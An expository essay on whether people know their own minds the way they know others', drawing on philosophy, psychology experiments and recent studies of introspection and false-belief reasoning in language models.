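The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that people learn about themselves in much the same way as they learn about others. A woman may conclude that her brother is vain from the way he takes criticism, and she could learn the same thing about herself from the same signs. She has more evidence about herself, because she is always present and can hear what she silently says to herself, but Ryle thought it was the same kind of evidence.

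The American philosopher George Herbert Mead, in lectures published in 1934, argued that people have no self to know until they interact with others. He thought children become aware of themselves by adopting the attitudes other people have towards them. In a ball game, for example, a child has to know what every other player expects of him, so he learns to see his own position from their point of view.

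Wilfrid Sellars told a story in 1956 about how talk of private thoughts might have begun. He imagined people who could talk only about public things, including what others say and do. One of them, Jones, notices that people also act intelligently when they are silent, and he explains this by supposing that something like speech goes on inside them. He teaches the theory to his companions. When Dick says "I'm thinking that it will rain", Jones checks this against Dick's behaviour and corrects him if it doesn't fit. Eventually, Dick can report his thoughts reliably without observing his own behaviour, but his concept of a thought still comes from a theory that Jones first applied to other people.

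In 1993, the psychologist Alison Gopnik used experiments with children to defend a similar view. She and Janet Astington had shown children a sweet box that turned out to contain pencils, then asked what they had thought was inside before they opened it. Many three-year-olds said pencils. They made the same mistake about what another child would think was in the box. Gopnik compared adults, who feel that they know their thoughts directly, to chess masters. In her comparison, the masters seem to just see that a king is in danger because they have forgotten the years of learning behind the judgment.

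Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, compares four accounts of how the two abilities are related. Three of them accept that people can introspect their own beliefs and wants. He defends the fourth, which denies it, and his argument has three main premises:

1. People have a single faculty for attributing beliefs, wants and decisions, and it evolved for understanding others.
2. This faculty receives only sensory information, which includes mental images and silent speech as well as sights and sounds.
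3. Beliefs, wants and decisions are not sensory.

The faculty therefore can't observe a person's own decisions and has to infer them. A man who finds himself looking for his umbrella and silently saying "better hurry" concludes that he has decided to go out. He makes the inference so fast that he doesn't notice it. Some critics doubt that there is a clear line between sensory states and other mental states, and a follower of Sellars could say that even someone who reports an itch is applying a learned theory to himself.

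### Four identical pairs of stockings

If people explain their own behaviour by interpreting it, they should make mistakes when the real cause is one that nobody would guess. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe many such mistakes in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row was the best quality, and explained why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have made a difference, virtually everyone said no.

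The effect is not very general. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists later studies in which people choosing among similar things tended to take one from the middle. The denials may also have been partly right. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers put off choosing until they had seen the later pairs. If so, the order of inspection mattered rather than the position on the table. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that some people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish.

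An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows avoids some of these problems by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job applicant's file and judged her in four ways. Five facts about the applicant varied between readers, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how facts like these would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

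| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The readers knew what had influenced their judgment of the applicant's intelligence, but the observers guessed this just as accurately, at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common ideas about what makes people seem intelligent or likeable, and that these ideas happen to be right about intelligence. They propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Aoki and colleagues apply much the same standard to language models when they test for privileged access.

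Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only five facts, and because it compares average answers, it could miss a few readers who knew themselves well. Nisbett and Wilson also allow that people might do better if someone coached them and interrupted them mid-judgment. The experiments also concern only self-explanation, which is one part of self-knowledge. A shopper who is wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings can still know which pair she prefers. So the results strongly support Carruthers about the causes of behaviour, but not about beliefs and wants themselves.

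### Using oneself as a model of others

The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks that understanding others depends on knowing oneself, rather than the reverse. One of his examples comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people about two men who reach an airport half an hour after their planes were due to leave. One man's plane left on time, while the other's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the people asked, 96% thought the second man would be more upset. Goldman doubts that people have a theory of emotion detailed enough to cover this case. He thinks they imagine being each man, let their own minds react, notice the reaction, and attribute it to him.

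On Goldman's version of simulation theory, people have to notice their own reaction before they can attribute it to someone else, so understanding others requires access to oneself. The theory also explains why knowing where an object is distorts people's answers on false-belief tasks, since they may fail to keep that knowledge out of the simulation.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich argued in 2003 that knowing oneself and understanding others are largely separate abilities. They proposed a simple monitoring mechanism that takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". This requires neither a theory of other people nor imagining oneself in their place.

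The three views differ about which combinations of abilities can exist.

| View | Understanding others without knowing oneself | Knowing oneself without understanding others |
|---|---|---|
| People interpret themselves as they interpret others | Possible if evidence such as silent speech is missing | Impossible |
| People understand others by simulation | Impossible, unless there is another way to understand others | Possible if someone can't imagine another position |
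| The abilities are separate | Possible | Possible |

### Children and patients

Most of the evidence from false-belief tasks supports the first view. In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues combined the results of 178 studies and found that young children were about as likely to be wrong about their own earlier beliefs as about someone else's. But the tasks about a child's own beliefs concern a belief the child no longer has, and the mechanism Nichols and Stich propose detects only present beliefs.

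Children do better when the question is about the present. Heinz Wimmer and colleagues reported in 1988 that many three-year-olds could say whether they themselves knew what was in a box, but misjudged whether another child knew, even after seeing whether that child had looked inside. This seems to be self-knowledge without understanding of others, but the children may not have been thinking about their own minds. Singh and colleagues mention Alex Byrne's theory that people answer "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A child could similarly answer "do you know what's in the box?" by trying to name the contents.

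Toby Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers, tested the link more directly in 2021. Autistic children and teenagers, who tend to find it harder to work out what others think, were less accurate than non-autistic participants when explicitly judging their own performance. Non-autistic adults became less accurate at the same task when they also had to think about another person's mind. Neither difference appeared on an indirect test of self-monitoring, of the kind used with animals. So explicit judgments about oneself probably share resources with social understanding, while a simpler kind of self-monitoring doesn't need it.

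Brain damage can reveal how people interpret their own behavior. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. They showed a chicken's claw to the half that controlled his speech and a snowy scene to the other half. He pointed to a picture of a chicken with one hand and a picture of a shovel with the other. He explained that the chicken went with the claw, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow, so he made up a sensible reason and apparently believed it. People with healthy brains may have access to causes of their actions that he lacked, but his case makes it hard to rely on the feeling of knowing why one did something.

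The best clinical evidence for simulation theory concerns emotion. In 2000, Andrew Calder and colleagues described a man with damage to the insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. He felt less disgust than other people and had trouble recognising disgust in faces and voices, although he recognised other emotions. This suggests that people use their own disgust to recognise it in others. But he had lost some of the feeling itself, which is different from having a feeling and not knowing it.

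### Borrowed words

On the first view, a learner without social concepts would have no words for explaining itself. AlphaZero assigns a value to each chess position but has no concept of expecting to win, so it could not explain a sacrifice by saying what it had expected. An engineer could give such a learner technical terms instead. Geiping trained language models to name the internal component that had just been selected. Such a report doesn't mention beliefs or wants.

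Geiping's method resembles the way Jones teaches Dick in Sellars's story. In both, something outside the learner checks its reports against other evidence and corrects them until they are reliable. Jones has to understand thoughts to do this, but Geiping's experiment needed only a record of what the model had done. So a model can explain itself in technical terms without understanding others, but it needs that understanding to explain itself by giving reasons, as in "I moved the knight because I thought you had overlooked the bishop".

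A language model has the opposite problem to AlphaZero's. It has learned a large vocabulary for describing minds, but people developed those words to describe people. Nisbett and Wilson's readers explained their judgments of intelligence correctly because the common ideas they relied on were true of people like them. A model that relies on the same ideas applies them to a different kind of system, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it incorrectly wrote that it had carried the 1, so it will probably be wrong more often than a person using the same method. Unlike Dick, an ordinary language model has also learned most of these words without anyone checking its use of them against its internal states.

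If Carruthers's theory is right, it is also easier for a machine to match people's self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues say that the inferential kind of self-knowledge is easier to achieve, and they criticize only the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their internal states. If people know their decisions by interpreting silent speech, then a model that interprets its own written reasoning does something similar. But anyone with access to that reasoning can interpret it as well as the model can, whereas nobody else can hear a person's silent speech.

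If Goldman is right, a machine that understands others by simulation needs some access to its own states, and it will be most accurate about systems that resemble it. Cuzzolin recommends that designers use a machine's model of itself as the starting point for its model of others, but leaves self-simulation by language models to future work. Carauleanu and colleagues' overlap training made models represent themselves and Bob more alike. This provides only part of what simulation needs, because a simulator also has to allow for the ways Bob differs from it.

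Lindsey reads the self-prediction experiments as showing that models are better at modelling themselves than other models. A simulator would have this advantage, but the grammar experiments in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) suggest that the advantage comes from similarity between models and is not specific to the self.

If understanding others and knowing oneself are separate abilities, a developer has to train and test each one. A model's good reasoning about where Maxi will look for his chocolate would then be no reason to trust what the model says about itself.

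### Testing both abilities in the same models

In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations while it read false-belief stories. Using these classifiers, they could predict both whether a statement was true in the story and whether the main character believed it. When the researchers altered the activations along the directions they had found, the model's answers about beliefs also changed. They described the model as representing the beliefs of self and others, but "self" means what the model represents as true in the story. Any reader has to distinguish what is true in a story from what a character believes, and can do so without thinking about themselves.

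Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, compared the two abilities directly and knew of no earlier work on language models that had done so. He tested 28 models, released since May 2024, on a text-based game. The player is in a room with a teammate and some opponents, who come and go while objects move between containers. At the end, one character has to name what is in a particular container, and a correct answer earns a point for that character's team. Before that, the player can either do nothing or give up half a point to tell or ask someone something.

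A good player tells the teammate what is in the bag only if the teammate missed a change. When the player has to answer, it should ask the teammate only if it left the room while others were still inside and might have moved something. The first case tests whether the model recognises someone else's ignorance, and the second tests whether it recognises its own. A model that always made the same move would get half the answers right.

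When the models had to choose immediately, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The best recent models matched people in recognising what others knew, but no model did notably better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. When the models could write out their reasoning first, the best did almost perfectly on every task. Ten people, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, did about equally well on all the tasks.

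When the models answer without written reasoning, they seem to understand others without knowing themselves. Goldman's theory does not allow this if they understand others by simulation, so they probably use some other method. But the tasks are not perfectly matched. The text describes the change that the teammate missed, while the player has to realise that there may have been a change the text doesn't mention. That is harder for a system that works from the text, whichever character is ignorant. Ackerman also found that, without written reasoning, scores for self-knowledge did not correlate with scores on the other tasks. This means little, because scores that are all close to chance have almost no real differences to correlate.

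The improvement with written reasoning fits the view that self-knowledge is interpretation. Ackerman notes that models often copied parts of the scene into their reasoning. Once a model has written that the player left before the others did, it can treat the player like any other character. But the "self" in this game is a character called "you", and knowing whether that character left the room requires no information about the model's activations. The game doesn't measure self-explanation, so we can't tell from it whether models that understand people better also give more accurate accounts of their own processing.

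Another way to study the link is to improve one ability and see whether the other improves. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) suggests that models with better self-monitoring might also reason better about others. It cites Courtland Leer and colleagues, who reduced a tutoring program's errors in predicting its users by prompting it to review its own thinking. But the program was reviewing its thinking about the users, so it may have improved simply by checking its guesses more carefully.

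Training a network to model itself can also make it simpler, an effect that is separate from insight. In 2024, Vickram Premakumar and colleagues trained small networks to sort pictures or film reviews and also to predict some of their own activations. The added task made the networks simpler by two measures, one of which was the spread of their weights.

A network trained to predict its own activations might reduce its error by becoming easier to predict, without learning anything more about itself. Suppose an activation is 3 for half the pictures and 1 for the rest, and the network always predicts 2. Each prediction is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1. If training moves the two values to 2.5 and 1.5, the error falls to 0.25, although the prediction is still 2.

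Premakumar and colleagues suggested that a system that becomes more predictable by modeling itself might also be easier for others to understand and cooperate with. Their experiment did not test this, because the networks had no partners. If they are right, such a system could help others understand it even if it never understands them.
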